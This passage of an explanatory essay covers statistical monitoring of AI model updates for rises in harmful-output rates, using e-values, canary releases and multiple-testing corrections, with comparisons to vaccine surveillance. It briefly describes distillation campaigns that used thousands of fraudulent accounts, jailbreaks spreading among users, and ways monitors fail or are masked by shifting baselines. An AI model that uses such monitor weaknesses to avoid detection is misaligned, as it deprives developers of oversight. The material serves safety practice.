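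A single customer can control many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid the distillation traffic among unrelated requests. The individual prompts looked harmless, so this isn't a case of rising incidents, but people who want harmful outputs could use the same kind of network.

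### Time of day, news and new users

Regular daily swings are easier to deal with. Suppose the rate is 15 per 100,000 for half of each day and 5 for the other half, so that it averages 10. If monitoring starts at the beginning of the busy half, the expected count is 2.5 incidents above the baseline by the end of that half. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 12%, and about 3% on the first day alone. If monitoring starts with the quiet half, the expected count never exceeds the baseline, so the 1% limit holds. Checking only once a day, at the hour when monitoring began, also restores the limit.

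News events don't average out so neatly. If one triples the rate on release day, the fortune takes about ten hours to reach 100.

A change in who uses the product can be harder to notice. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot platforms, the share of toxic conversations was roughly 3% to 4% on Perplexity and 11% to 13% on Grok. The platforms run different models, so differences between their users explain at most part of that gap. Suppose one group of users has three times the incident rate of everyone else and grows from 10% to 20% of traffic. The overall rate rises from 10 to 11.7 even though the model hasn't changed. A bet on a doubling of the rate then has about a 6% chance of a false alarm, and the five-way split is certain to raise one eventually.

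Users also adapt to the model. They may probe a new version out of curiosity, or take weeks to find its weak points. When Anthropic released a new model during one of the data-collection campaigns, the company running the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Traffic in the first days after an update is therefore a poor guide to traffic in the following months, even though those first days are when the developer most wants to know whether harmful outputs have risen.

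### A monitor that fired in every run

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) measured how badly these guarantees can fail in practice for a forecasting system. A fixed model predicts a stream of numbers, and a small adaptive filter corrects the predictions as the true values arrive. A monitor watches the filter's errors. At each step it ranks the latest error against the previous 250 and bets that it will be unusually large. When the fortune reaches 20, which corresponds to a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor signals that the data have changed, the filter adapts faster for a while, and the fortune restarts at 1.

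The 5% limit assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. Han and Qu fixed their design in advance and ran it on five real data streams, including weather and electricity, with three forecasting models, three versions of the monitored system and three random seeds. The monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs, whereas at most about 7 would be expected to have one if the errors were exchangeable. The first alarm came after a median of 460 steps, and each run had between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

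On synthetic exchangeable scores, the same implementation fired in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the code wasn't at fault. Han and Qu then fed the complete system a smooth, predictable pattern with independent noise and no drift. It fired in all 60 runs, 33 to 42 times in each, starting within the first 67 steps. The filter's errors depend on earlier ones because it learns from them and because it responds to alarms. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Overlapping forecasts add to the dependence, since each covers 96 steps and shares 95 of them with the next.

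Replacing the monitor with e-detectors didn't help. On the recorded data, both the CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts versions raised alarms in all 135 runs, even at a threshold of 100,000. At a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with the one to five expected on exchangeable data.

The alarms also made errors worse. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the filter in its fast-adapting state, and its peak error was 12 times that of a filter with no monitor. With the other two forecasting models, a step that partly reset the filter after each alarm caused errors to grow out of control in all six runs. The most useful part of the system was a simple rule that limited the influence of isolated extreme values, which needed no statistical guarantee.

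The monitor in these runs checked forecasts, not harmful outputs, and it tested exchangeability, a much stricter claim than an incident monitor tests. Real weather isn't exchangeable, so in a narrow sense many of the 135 runs contained correct alarms about changes that didn't matter. A falling incident rate, or one that varies below the baseline, violates exchangeability but not the condition for betting on incidents. The 60 runs without drift are more worrying for chatbots, because a developer can easily build a similar loop. For example, if an incident prompts the judge to grade the rest of that user's conversation, the next graded output is far more likely than usual to be an incident, so the monitor's own sampling breaks the condition.

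### Odds estimated from data

A bet can also be unfair because its odds are wrong. Setting the odds for yes/no labels requires only the baseline rate of harmful outputs, but monitors that bet on a judge's scores have to estimate much more.

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) monitor single tasks by AI agents. A judge scores the agent's work after each step, and the monitor stops tasks that seem likely to fail. The null hypothesis is that the task will succeed. The ideal e-process is the likelihood ratio of the scores so far, with failed tasks in the numerator and successful ones in the denominator. The true ratio is unknown, so they estimate it with classifiers trained on finished tasks. The estimated ratio is not exactly an e-process, so a threshold of 1/α no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α. They instead set the threshold from the highest values that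 the ratio reached in a separate set of successful tasks.

This kept false alarms within the limit on all six datasets. A variant of Ville's threshold, applied to the same estimated ratios, let false alarms exceed the limit on two of the three datasets shown in detail.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this method with a much simpler one that raises an alarm the first time the judge's safety score falls below a cut-off calibrated on labelled examples. They tested both on solutions to maths problems and on harmful conversations. The simple cut-offs caught about as many failures as the e-value monitors and flagged them earlier, on average about halfway through an incorrect maths solution. With the 1/α threshold, E-valuator's false-alarm rate exceeded the limit on one model's maths solutions, at limits of both 5% and 10%.

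The two papers differ on how well simple cut-offs work. In Sadhuka and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a calibrated cut-off caught 36% of failures and E-valuator caught 78%, with a 40% limit on false alarms. The two papers used different judges, and accumulating evidence may help less when the judge is better.

We can learn little from either result about monitoring a rate. A developer can calibrate a cut-off for conversations using thousands of finished ones, but a product's incident rate is tracked over a single stream that never ends. With the settings Sadhuka and colleagues use, a 1% limit requires at least 765 successful examples. For a rate monitor, each example would be an entire monitoring period in which nothing went wrong.

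### Random assignment, with each user counted once

The best remedy is to run both models at once on randomly assigned users. Time of day, most news events and changes in the mix of users then affect both models alike, so the two-stream test accounts for them.

Randomly assigning users to the old or new model doesn't stop clusters of incidents from causing false alarms. Each incident from the new model multiplies the fortune by 4/3, so a single user of that model with 17 graded incidents can still raise the alarm. The developer can fix this by counting each user only once, at their first graded incident, and not using their assignment until then. If the update makes no difference to anybody, that incident would have happened at the same moment under either model. With an even split, the user is therefore on the new model with probability one half, whatever came before, so the randomisation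 alone makes the bet fair. This holds even if a jailbreak spreads to hundreds of people, because each was assigned separately.

Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, extend this idea to estimate how many users would have had an incident by now if everyone had been on the new model, and how many if everyone had been on the old one. They treat each user's possible outcomes as fixed and only the assignment to a model as random, so they need no model of seasons or user behaviour. They build a confidence sequence for each total, giving each half of the error budget. In a real canary test with devices split evenly between two software versions, they counted each device once if it ran out of memory, and the increase in such devices showed up almost immediately.

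Their guarantee is approximate and needs a reasonable number of events. In the running example, detecting a doubling would take about 125 affected users, compared with 81 incidents for the best bet in the two-stream test.

Lindon and Kallus assume that one user's assignment doesn't affect another user. If someone discovers a jailbreak on the new model that also works on the old one, incidents rise in both groups and the comparison misses part of the harm. Misusers who can tell which accounts have the new model may also move their activity there, as the data collectors did with Anthropic's release. Customers who build on a developer's models often choose their own model version, so their assignment isn't random.

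Counting users also causes problems when the judge grades the two models' outputs at different rates. If it grades one in ten outputs from the new model and one in 190 from the old, a user with 50 harmful outputs is almost certain to be counted on the new model but has only a 23% chance of being counted on the old one. The envelopes are then no longer evenly split, and the test becomes more likely to miss a rise. To avoid this, the developer can sample users at different rates for the two models and grade the same share of each sampled user's outputs.

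Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* describes a related problem in experiments, which it calls the "peeking problem 2.0". If a user's average changes each time new measurements arrive, false positives rise above the nominal rate even with a sequential test. Measuring every user over the same fixed period avoids this, but a seven-day measure gives no results for seven days. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* keeps all the data and adjusts the standard errors for repeated measurements of the same user. This brought false positives back to 5% in simulations, but those simulations used group-sequential tests, not e-processes. A first incident doesn't have the same problem, because later data can't change it once it has happened.

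Counting users instead of incidents slows detection. If affected users have two graded incidents each on average, counting users takes about twice as many outputs to detect a rise as counting incidents would if the incidents were independent. Counting users also misses a rise in which an update gives the same people more harmful outputs.

### Separate baselines and wider margins

Without a second model to compare with, the developer can give different parts of the traffic their own baselines. A separate p<sub>0</sub> for day and night removes the daily swing, and one for each type of user removes the effect of a changing mix of users. The bets remain fair as long as the rate within each part stays at or below its baseline. When incidents are rare, the traffic can't be divided very finely. At ten incidents a day, a month of logs contains about 12 for each hour of the day. This leaves each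 hourly baseline uncertain by nearly 30%, so two or three broad periods are more realistic.

A tolerance margin also covers small drifts that nobody can specify in advance, but it slows detection. If the true rate rises to 20, a limit of 12 instead of 10 raises the number of outputs needed from 119,000 to 208,000. A limit of 15 raises it to 611,000, or six days of grading. Margins don't help with clusters of incidents, because after a persistent user's first incident the chance of another is close to 100%, which is above any sensible limit.

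### Running the old model against itself

Before trusting a monitor, the developer can test it in an old-against-old trial. Both groups of users get the same model, as in the dashboard example from Johari and colleagues, so every alarm is false. Han and Qu recommend a similar check for any monitor presented as having an anytime-valid guarantee. The developer runs the deployed code on data without a change, for as long as it will run in practice, and publishes the number of alarms.

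Such trials are good at exposing gross failures, such as alarms in all 60 of 60 runs, but bad at confirming a 1% limit. Even no alarms in 60 runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without an alarm, or about 25 years of month-long runs.

Replaying old logs solves part of this problem. The developer can take one month of traffic from the old model, randomly divide the users into two imaginary groups, run the test, and repeat this thousands of times. Lindon and Kallus check their method this way, with 200 random assignments of the same simulated users. In 99% of them, their 95% confidence sequence contained the true difference at every moment. Replays show whether heavy users or a coding error cause too many false alarms. For a monitor that compares new traffic with a historical baseline, however, a year of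 logs contains only 12 separate months, and even 12 months without an alarm can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%. Trials with the old model also can't show how people will behave once they have a new one to explore.

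## How do you run many monitors and act on an alarm?

A 1% limit on false alarms covers one monitor watching one update. Suppose a developer updates its model fifty times a year and tests each update at 1%. Even if every update is harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is about 40%. If the developer also tracks 20 kinds of harm in ten languages, each update has 200 monitors, and the chance of a false alarm for a single update is 87%. (Both figures treat the monitors as independent and ignore overshoot.)

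### Limits per release and per year

A 40% chance of at least one false alarm a year amounts to one every two years on average, which many developers could accept. A developer who wants a 1% limit for the whole year can set a limit of 0.02% for each of the fifty releases. The threshold then rises from 100 to 5,000, and detecting a doubling in the rate of harmful outputs takes 221,000 outputs instead of 119,000.

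If the releases never end, later ones need smaller shares of the lifetime limit, just as later gamblers needed smaller starting stakes under a permanent 1% limit. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives update number j a share proportional to 1/j². With a lifetime limit of 1%, detecting a doubling would take 335,000 outputs for the 50th update and 454,000 for the 500th. The developer can't reset the count after a bad update, since that would use the same shares twice.

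Alternatively, the developer can run one e-detector across all releases and control only its average run length. The number of releases then doesn't matter, as long as the baseline stays the same.

### Two hundred monitors

The simplest correction for many monitors, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of monitors. With 200 monitors, each threshold rises from 100 to 20,000. The threshold's logarithm rises from 4.6 to 9.9, so the delay roughly doubles. Detecting a doubling in a category that has 10 incidents a day by itself would take 256,000 outputs.

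Most categories are much rarer than that, which delays detection far more than the correction does. If the ten daily incidents are spread evenly over 200 monitors, each monitor records one every 20 days. A doubling in one of them would take 239 days to detect without correction and 513 days with it. Narrow monitors are useful mainly for large, local rises. A tenfold rise in one category takes about two weeks to detect, and a hundredfold rise about half a day. The tenfold rise would lift the overall rate by less than 5%, so the overall monitor would probably miss it.

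You can split the budget unevenly. If the overall monitor gets half and the 200 narrow ones share the rest, the overall monitor detects a doubling only about four hours later than it would with the whole budget.

Averaging the 200 e-values is never slower than the Bonferroni correction at detecting that the rate of harmful outputs has risen in some category. The average reaches 100 if one monitor reaches 20,000, but also if ten monitors reach 2,000 each. It is valid however the monitors depend on each other, and they can be dependent here because one output can count as harmful in several categories. But the average doesn't identify which categories have risen.

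### Limiting the share of false alarms

A team that investigates many alarms may accept some false ones if they are a small share of the total. The expected share of alarms that are false is called the false discovery rate. The e-BH procedure, which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas introduced in 2022, keeps this rate within a chosen limit q. The developer sorts the K monitors' e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(qk), and raises alarms for the k monitors with the largest e-values. With 200 monitors and a limit of 10%, a single alarm requires an e-value of at least 2,000, while ten alarms require e-values of at least 200 each.

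The proof is short. If the procedure reports R monitors, each of them has an e-value E of at least K/(qR), so its share of the report, 1/R, is at most qE/K. The false share is then at most q/K times the sum of the e-values of all unchanged monitors. There are at most K of these, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most q. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) notes that the proof also works for e-processes at any stopping time, if they share the same information.

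If nothing has changed in any category, every alarm is false, so a 10% limit allows a 10% chance of raising any. That chance is fine for deciding which transcripts to read, but too high for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

Alarms from e-BH can also disappear as more data arrive. Suppose there are two monitors and the limit on the false discovery rate is 10%. The procedure reports both monitors if both e-values reach 10, or one alone if its e-value reaches 20. If the e-values are 12 and 11 today but 15 and 8 tomorrow, it reports both monitors today and neither tomorrow. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that collecting more data should never remove a discovery. Using each monitor's highest e-value so far would prevent this, but they construct an example in which it raises the false discovery rate to about 1.08 times the limit.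 An excess that small would hardly matter compared with a judge's errors, but one example doesn't show how large the excess can get.

### When monitors use different information

Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) describe a subtler problem in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets half of their fortune on heads each time they play a fair coin toss. A second stream shows each toss one step early. The gambler plays once, then looks at the second stream and plays again only if the next toss will be heads. Their expected fortune is then 1.25 units, although each stream is fair on its own.

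Something similar could happen if reviewers label violence within hours but fraud only after three days. Some outputs involve both, so the violence labels can help predict fraud labels that haven't arrived yet. Ville's inequality still holds for each monitor, so the Bonferroni correction is safe. With e-BH, the false discovery rate for K monitors could rise to as much as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K times the limit, which is about 5.9 times for 200 monitors.

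Wang and colleagues show that the guarantee holds if new labels depend on the past only through information that every monitor already has. The easiest way to avoid the problem is to wait until all of an output's labels have arrived before adding it to the record. Otherwise, the developer can replace each fortune with √M − 1, where M is the fortune's highest value so far. This also stops alarms from disappearing, but a monitor that needed to reach 2,000 now has to reach about 4 million, which doubles the delay again.

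Permanent monitoring needs a different kind of limit. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) points out that a false alarm is inevitable if monitoring runs long enough, and that if nothing has changed, all the changes reported at that point are false. The paper therefore divides the false discovery rate by the expected monitoring time and calls the result "error over patience". A developer who accepts a 10% false discovery rate over an expected 100 days would limit this to 0.1% per day. Applying e-BH to one e-detector per category, with q set to 0.1%, meets this limit. In the paper's simulations with fixed change times, this method reported more real changes, and sooner, than a CUSUM adjusted for elapsed time. Methods that only had to detect a change somewhere could raise the alarm even sooner.

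### Searching for an affected group

An update may harm users who don't fit any category on the developer's list. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor can search for such a group while testing. At each step, the auditor picks a subgroup based on all earlier results, draws a random case from it, and bets that the system does worse there than a required standard.

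They test two opposed null hypotheses:

- The model's null is that every subgroup above a minimum size meets the standard. Rejecting it means that the audit has found a failure.
- The auditor's null is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's search will settle on subgroups that fail. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

If the model's null is true, the auditor can't expect to profit from betting on any subgroup. They can therefore switch subgroups as often as they like without correcting for how many they tried, because all the bets draw on a single fortune. Each test can use the full α because the two nulls can't both be true. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null has any useful power before case m, so betting on a pass starts only at case m.

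In one experiment, a simulated model answered 448 graduate-level science questions, with a required accuracy of 85%. Faulty versions of the model did worse on chemistry. The most successful method learned how large to make its bets and allowed for the time the auditor needed to find the weak spot. An auditor who already knew the weak spot could finish in 15 to 25 questions. Audits that sampled evenly across known subjects often passed faulty models.

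Zhou and colleagues also audited a real language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor wasn't told the categories, yet it drew more cases from those with low agreement. They warn that passing a weak audit doesn't show that a system is robust. Both nulls can be false when a fault exists but the auditor's search can't find it.

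Such short audits work because the failures were common. If a subgroup has 100 incidents per 100,000 outputs and the limit is 10 per 100,000, the auditor needs about 3,300 outputs from that subgroup, even after identifying it. A single limit for all subgroups also suits incidents poorly, because some topics always produce more of them.

A canary release can avoid the second problem. When an incident occurs, the developer reads only the first prompt of the conversation, uses past incidents to decide how much to bet that the new model answered, and then looks up which model did. If traffic and grading are split evenly and each user is counted once, the new model has at most a 50% chance of being responsible for an incident on any kind of prompt, unless the update has made some kind worse. The developer can therefore bet more on whichever topic looks suspicious. The developer mustn't read the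 answer before betting, because its style may reveal the model.

### Showing that an update is acceptable

The absence of an alarm doesn't show that an update is safe. To show that it is, the developer has to test the opposite null hypothesis, that the rate of incidents is at or above a stated tolerance. The gambler now bets on a low rate. With a tolerance of 15 per 100,000 and a bet on a rate of 10 per 100,000, each incident multiplies the fortune by 2/3 and each harmless output multiplies it by about 1.00005.

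The table shows how many graded outputs this takes on average, ignoring overshoot, if the update has changed nothing.

| Tolerance | Baseline known to be 10 per 100,000 | Evenly split canary |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the baseline | 150,000 | 782,000 |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 487,000 | 2,256,000 |
| 1.2 times the baseline | 2,605,000 | 11,100,000 |

A developer who grades 100,000 outputs a day, releases weekly and relies on a canary usually can't rule out even a doubling of the harm rate before the next update. For harms that should never happen, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 4.6 million graded outputs with no incidents.

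The developer can run this test alongside the alarm. The rate can't be both at most 10 and at least 15, so if each test has at most a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting its null hypothesis, the total chance of a wrong conclusion is also at most 1%. If the true rate is 12, both tests may reject their null hypotheses, and both would be right, because the update raised the rate by less than the tolerance. If neither test has finished, the result is inconclusive. Lonkar recommends keeping the old version in that case, as after a failed test, but recording the two outcomes separately.

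If each of fifty updates may raise the rate of harmful outputs by 5% over the last, the final rate can be more than eleven times the original. Lonkar therefore compares every update with a fixed reference version. Replacing the reference requires a separate test of the new reference against the old one, with its own stated tolerance, so that the total permitted decline stays known.

Lonkar also used synthetic scores to simulate an overgenerous judge. A test that ignored the judge's bias accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten updates. A version that measured the bias on separate data for each update accepted no harmful updates. However, Lonkar's method relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is far too loose for rare harms. Estimating a change in the harm rate to within 5 per 100,000 would take about 3.7 billion prompts, even with a perfect judge.

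### Matching the response to the evidence

A developer can respond to suspicious data in other ways before reversing an update. Ramdas and Wang note that when there are more than two possible actions, any rule that guarantees a limit on risk has to compare e-values with thresholds. The developer can simply set each threshold by dividing the cost of the response by the amount they are willing to waste on it, on average, when nothing is wrong. The table uses invented costs and allows an average waste of $2,000 per response.

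| Response | Cost if unnecessary | E-value needed | Highest chance of acting needlessly | Time to reach it after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade more outputs | $10,000 | 5 | 20% | 10 hours |
| Have people review transcripts | $40,000 | 20 | 5% | 19 hours |
| Halt the rollout | $200,000 | 100 | 1% | 29 hours |
| Return to the old model | $2,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 43 hours |

By Ville's inequality, each response to a harmless update wastes at most $2,000 on average, so all four waste at most $8,000. The early responses also speed up the later ones. If the developer triples the grading when the e-value reaches 5, getting from there to 1,000 takes 11 hours instead of 33. The extra outputs graded have to be a random sample, not more outputs from users who have just had an incident. Automatic responses also need testing because they can do damage, as they did in Han and Qu's forecasting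 system.

### Setting α from the costs

The usual 1% and 5% limits are conventions. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* describes an alternative from Shiryaev, who minimised the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the expected delay. In the running example, let F be the cost of a false alarm, H the cost of one day at the doubled rate, and π the probability that an update doubles the rate. The logarithm of the fortune grows by 3.86 a day after a doubling, so the expected cost is roughly

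(1 − π) × F × α + π × H × ln(1/α)/3.86

This is lowest when

α = π × H / ((1 − π) × 3.86 × F)

If one update in ten doubles the rate, α should be about 1% when a false alarm is three times as bad as a day of doubled harm, about 3% when the two are equally bad, and 29% when a day of doubled harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm. In the last case, the developer should act on slight evidence. Nobody knows precisely how bad each outcome is, but even rough guesses are a better basis for α than habit.

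The formula assumes that each day of delay does the same amount of harm. When harm spreads, as it does with a jailbreak, later days do more. The same review describes H. Vincent Poor's version of the CUSUM for harm that grows exponentially with delay. This version adds a constant to the running sum at every step, regardless of the data.

Some harms are so severe that the developer has to act on a single incident, whether or not the update made them more common. An example is the model giving someone working instructions for a biological weapon. If the old model also gives such instructions, returning to it won't help, and the developer needs a different fix. Acting on one incident is even more important when the judge grades only a sample of outputs. If it grades one in a hundred, each incident it finds represents about a hundred in the full traffic. The developer should list such harms in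 advance, have a person confirm the label immediately, and restrict the model without waiting for an e-value. Lonkar likewise treats some requirements as mandatory, so that good average scores can't compensate for breaking them.

### Staged rollouts

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how Uber combines a sequential test with a gradual release. In its example, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and everyone. Until the last stage, the test compares users who have the feature with a control group of the same size. An alert pauses or reverses the rollout, and a separate rule determines when to expand it.

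Zhao and colleagues compared three such rules. The first follows a fixed timetable. The second makes each stage large enough to have adequate power to detect a specified difference. The third expands the rollout as fast as possible, as long as the estimated probability of exceeding the permitted loss stays below 10%. They tested the rules on real data from a harmless feature, adding an artificial 5% change in some runs. The third rule detected the change after 44 hours on average, compared with 52 to 58 hours for the others, and finished harmless rollouts sooner. It exceeded the permitted loss in 12% of runs with the artificial change, compared with 22% for the faster of the two fixed timetables tested.

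Uber's test measured something that happened in about 70% of sessions, so roughly 10,000 observations were enough. When incidents are rare, one day per rollout stage is far too fast. If an update has doubled the incident rate and grading is split evenly between the models, the e-value is typically only about 30 after four days, and on the fifth day every user would get the harmful model. The developer would do better to keep the update at 1% of traffic and devote half the grading to it. The alarm would then come after about 5.4 days, and users would encounter about 54 extra incidents, compared with 760 in the first four days of the faster schedule.

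### Restarting after an alarm

After an alarm, the developer may find a fault in the judge, fix it, and restart the monitor at 1. The restarted monitor has its own 1% chance of a false alarm, so it needs a share of the yearly false-alarm budget. If the baseline and the other assumptions are right, the chance of two false alarms in a row is at most one in 10,000. A developer who has dismissed two alarms on the same model should therefore suspect the baseline or the investigation before blaming chance.

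Raising the baseline to match the new rate can stop the alarms while hiding a real increase in harm. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a similar danger in a system that checks hundreds of thousands of changes a day at Google. The system learns what is normal from earlier releases, so if an engineer keeps retrying a release with a dangerous fault, the system eventually stops flagging it. Users have also ignored a failed check and released broken software. The paper recommends using a few strong measures instead of many weak ones, and the system now explains its verdicts in plain language to build trust.

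Retrying also weakens the test for acceptability. If a developer keeps adjusting a harmful update and resubmitting it, each version that is still too harmful has up to a 1% chance of passing. After fifty attempts, the chance that at least one has passed can reach 40%, so every attempt, including failed ones, has to count against the same error budget.

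## Who already monitors rare harms this way?

US health agencies have used sequential tests to monitor vaccine side effects since 2005, and Netflix uses them to check new software. OpenAI has described how it forecasts and counts rare misbehaviour in ChatGPT, and outside researchers have started to test AI services with e-values.

### Vaccines

In late 1998, US doctors began giving infants Rotashield, a new vaccine against rotavirus. Over 500,000 infants received it before it left the market. Studies then found that it had raised the risk of a dangerous bowel blockage more than 20-fold between 3 and 14 days after vaccination. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes how this episode and the late withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx pushed US agencies to look for harm closer to real time. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention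 (CDC), already held the health records of about nine million members of US health plans. From 2005, it updated its counts of selected outcomes every week and tested them as they came in.

The project started with Wald's test and soon had trouble because the test requires choosing the size of the rise in advance. For one new childhood vaccine, a test for a doubling and a test for a 20% rise gave opposite answers. Davis explains that this can happen if the true risk is 20% higher, because the data then favour a 20% rise over no rise but also favour no rise over a doubling. (Davis first describes the two results the other way round, but the same data can't favour both a doubling over no rise and no rise over a 20% rise.) For the same reason, the test for a doubling in the running example usually gives an all-clear at 12 incidents per 100,000.

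Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, to get around this. At each look, it compares the baseline with whichever higher rate fits the data best. If investigators expected μ cases and have seen c, and c is larger than μ, the ratio is

(c/μ)<sup>c</sup> × e<sup>μ−c</sup>

MaxSPRT's statistic is a bet chosen in hindsight, so it isn't an e-value, and a threshold of 1/α would not keep the chance of a false alarm within α. The user instead chooses α and a maximum length of surveillance, then calculates a higher threshold that does keep the chance within α, but only for that period.

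Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) report in *Active surveillance for adverse events* that, in its first three years, the project monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each and got ten signals, only one of which was real.

The real signal concerned MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. According to *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*, it came from about 43,000 doses given between February 2006 and August 2007. Seizures caused by fever were about twice as common 7 to 10 days after MMRV as after the same protection given as two separate injections. The investigators checked whether the seizures clustered in time, ran a regression, and read the patients' charts. The increase remained after these checks, with a final estimate of 1.98 times the risk (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). CDC's *Recommendations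 from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* reports that the government's vaccine advisers heard the findings on 27 February 2008, six months after the last of those doses. The committee dropped its preference for the combined vaccine, and the CDC later recommended separate injections for the first dose unless a parent preferred otherwise.

The project also produced false signals. Menactra, a meningitis vaccine, set off an alarm for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, when the fifth case appeared; investigators had expected 0.97 cases by then. By the formula above, five cases are about 65 times as probable at the best-fitting rate as at the baseline, and a single planned test would give a p-value of 0.3%. Reviewers then read the five charts and confirmed none of the cases. This account comes from *Data Needs for Signal Refinement* (Lieu, 2010), a set of slides by one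 of the project's investigators. Davis writes that surveillance showed no signal for Menactra and the syndrome. The two sources may describe different stages of the surveillance.

Lieu goes through most of the other false signals as well.

| Vaccine and outcome | What investigators found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| MMRV and allergic reactions | Background rates had risen in recent years | Took the baseline from 2005–06 only |
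| HPV vaccine and allergic reactions | The baseline came from very few cases | Switched to a version of MaxSPRT that allows for an uncertain baseline |
| MMRV and low platelet counts | The baseline covered all children, not recently vaccinated ones | Used the rate after an older vaccine, which was twice as high |
| MMRV and loss of coordination | 20 of 21 cases reviewed at one site were coding errors | Excluded the site |
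| RotaTeq and intestinal bleeding | Bleeding depended on age | Adjusted the baseline for age |
| RotaTeq and intestinal bleeding, again | The baseline had probably drifted | Compared with children getting other vaccines at the same time |
| HPV vaccine and appendicitis | One very early case | Put it down to chance |

The appendicitis signal resembles the p-value alarm in the first minute and a half of the running example. One case occurred in the first 25 vaccinations, against an expected 0.009. That gives a ratio of 42, above the threshold of 40. After nearly two more years of data, there were 19 cases against an expected 16.4.

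Lieu attributes three of the nine false signals to chance, which is roughly what the error limit allows. The limit seems to have been 5% per test, so 30 tests would produce up to 1.5 false alarms on average, and three or more would not be surprising. The other six came from problems with baselines, coding and confounding, which no threshold controls. A developer who uses an automated judge and a baseline from old logs should expect a similar mix.

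The investigators looked for faults only after an alarm, and each time they changed the baseline or the data, the signal went away. This carries some risk, because a team that tries enough corrections can probably make a real rise disappear too. The best protection here was the chart review, which checked whether the patient's record actually showed a seizure or a nerve disorder. The MMRV signal remained after the same scrutiny.

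### The baseline problem has not gone away

In *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, Hu, Shoaibi and colleagues (2024) report that the US Food and Drug Administration recently used MaxSPRT on a much larger scale. They followed 4.1 million vaccinated children and tested 15 outcomes every month, with a 1% limit on false alarms for each test. They began testing an outcome only once it had three cases, so a single early case couldn't raise an alarm.

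Two outcomes produced signals. One was heart inflammation in 12- to 17-year-olds, which other studies had already linked to these vaccines. The other, seizures in children aged two to five, was new. The team found no faults in the data, but the seizure result depended heavily on the baseline year. They had used 2020, and background seizure rates were 1.7 to 1.9 times as high in 2019 and 2.2 to 2.4 times as high in 2022. With the 2022 baseline, the signal disappeared. With the 2019 baseline, it remained for one vaccine (Moderna's) in two of three databases. The signal may or may not be real, and running the test for longer wouldn't settle it, because if the normal rate is really twice the baseline, more data only make a false alarm more likely.

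Vaccine safety studies commonly use sequential tests. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 vaccine studies published between 2018 and mid-2024. About 61% used some form of MaxSPRT, a sequential test, and 78% compared vaccinated people with historical rates. Only a third followed up their signals with a more careful study. *Vaccine Surveillance Method in Observational Data*, from the international health-data research network OHDSI, quotes one of the network's researchers as saying that any signal from a historical comparison is probably false until a better study confirms it.

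An AI developer can randomly choose who gets an updated model, which vaccine researchers mostly can't do once a vaccine is on the market. I think the vaccine record is the best available argument for using a canary release rather than a comparison with last month's logs.

The vaccine studies also include a way to handle late labels. The Datalink has often waited 12 weeks for records to fill up before testing. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* instead scales down the expected count. If only 60% of cases normally reach the database by a given date, the researchers compare the cases so far with 60% of the baseline. A developer could do the same with reviewers' labels, as long as reviewers don't report harmful outputs faster than they used to. If they start reporting the worst cases first, the scaled baseline will be too low, causing false alarms.

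### Doctors and surgeons

Patients differ in how likely they are to die, so a surgeon who accepts difficult cases will look dangerous on a simple count. A risk-adjusted version of Wald's test gives each patient their own baseline. Suppose a statistical model puts a patient's risk of death at p, and the test looks for a doubling of the odds. Then

- a death multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2/(1 + p)
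- a survival multiplies it by 1/(1 + p)

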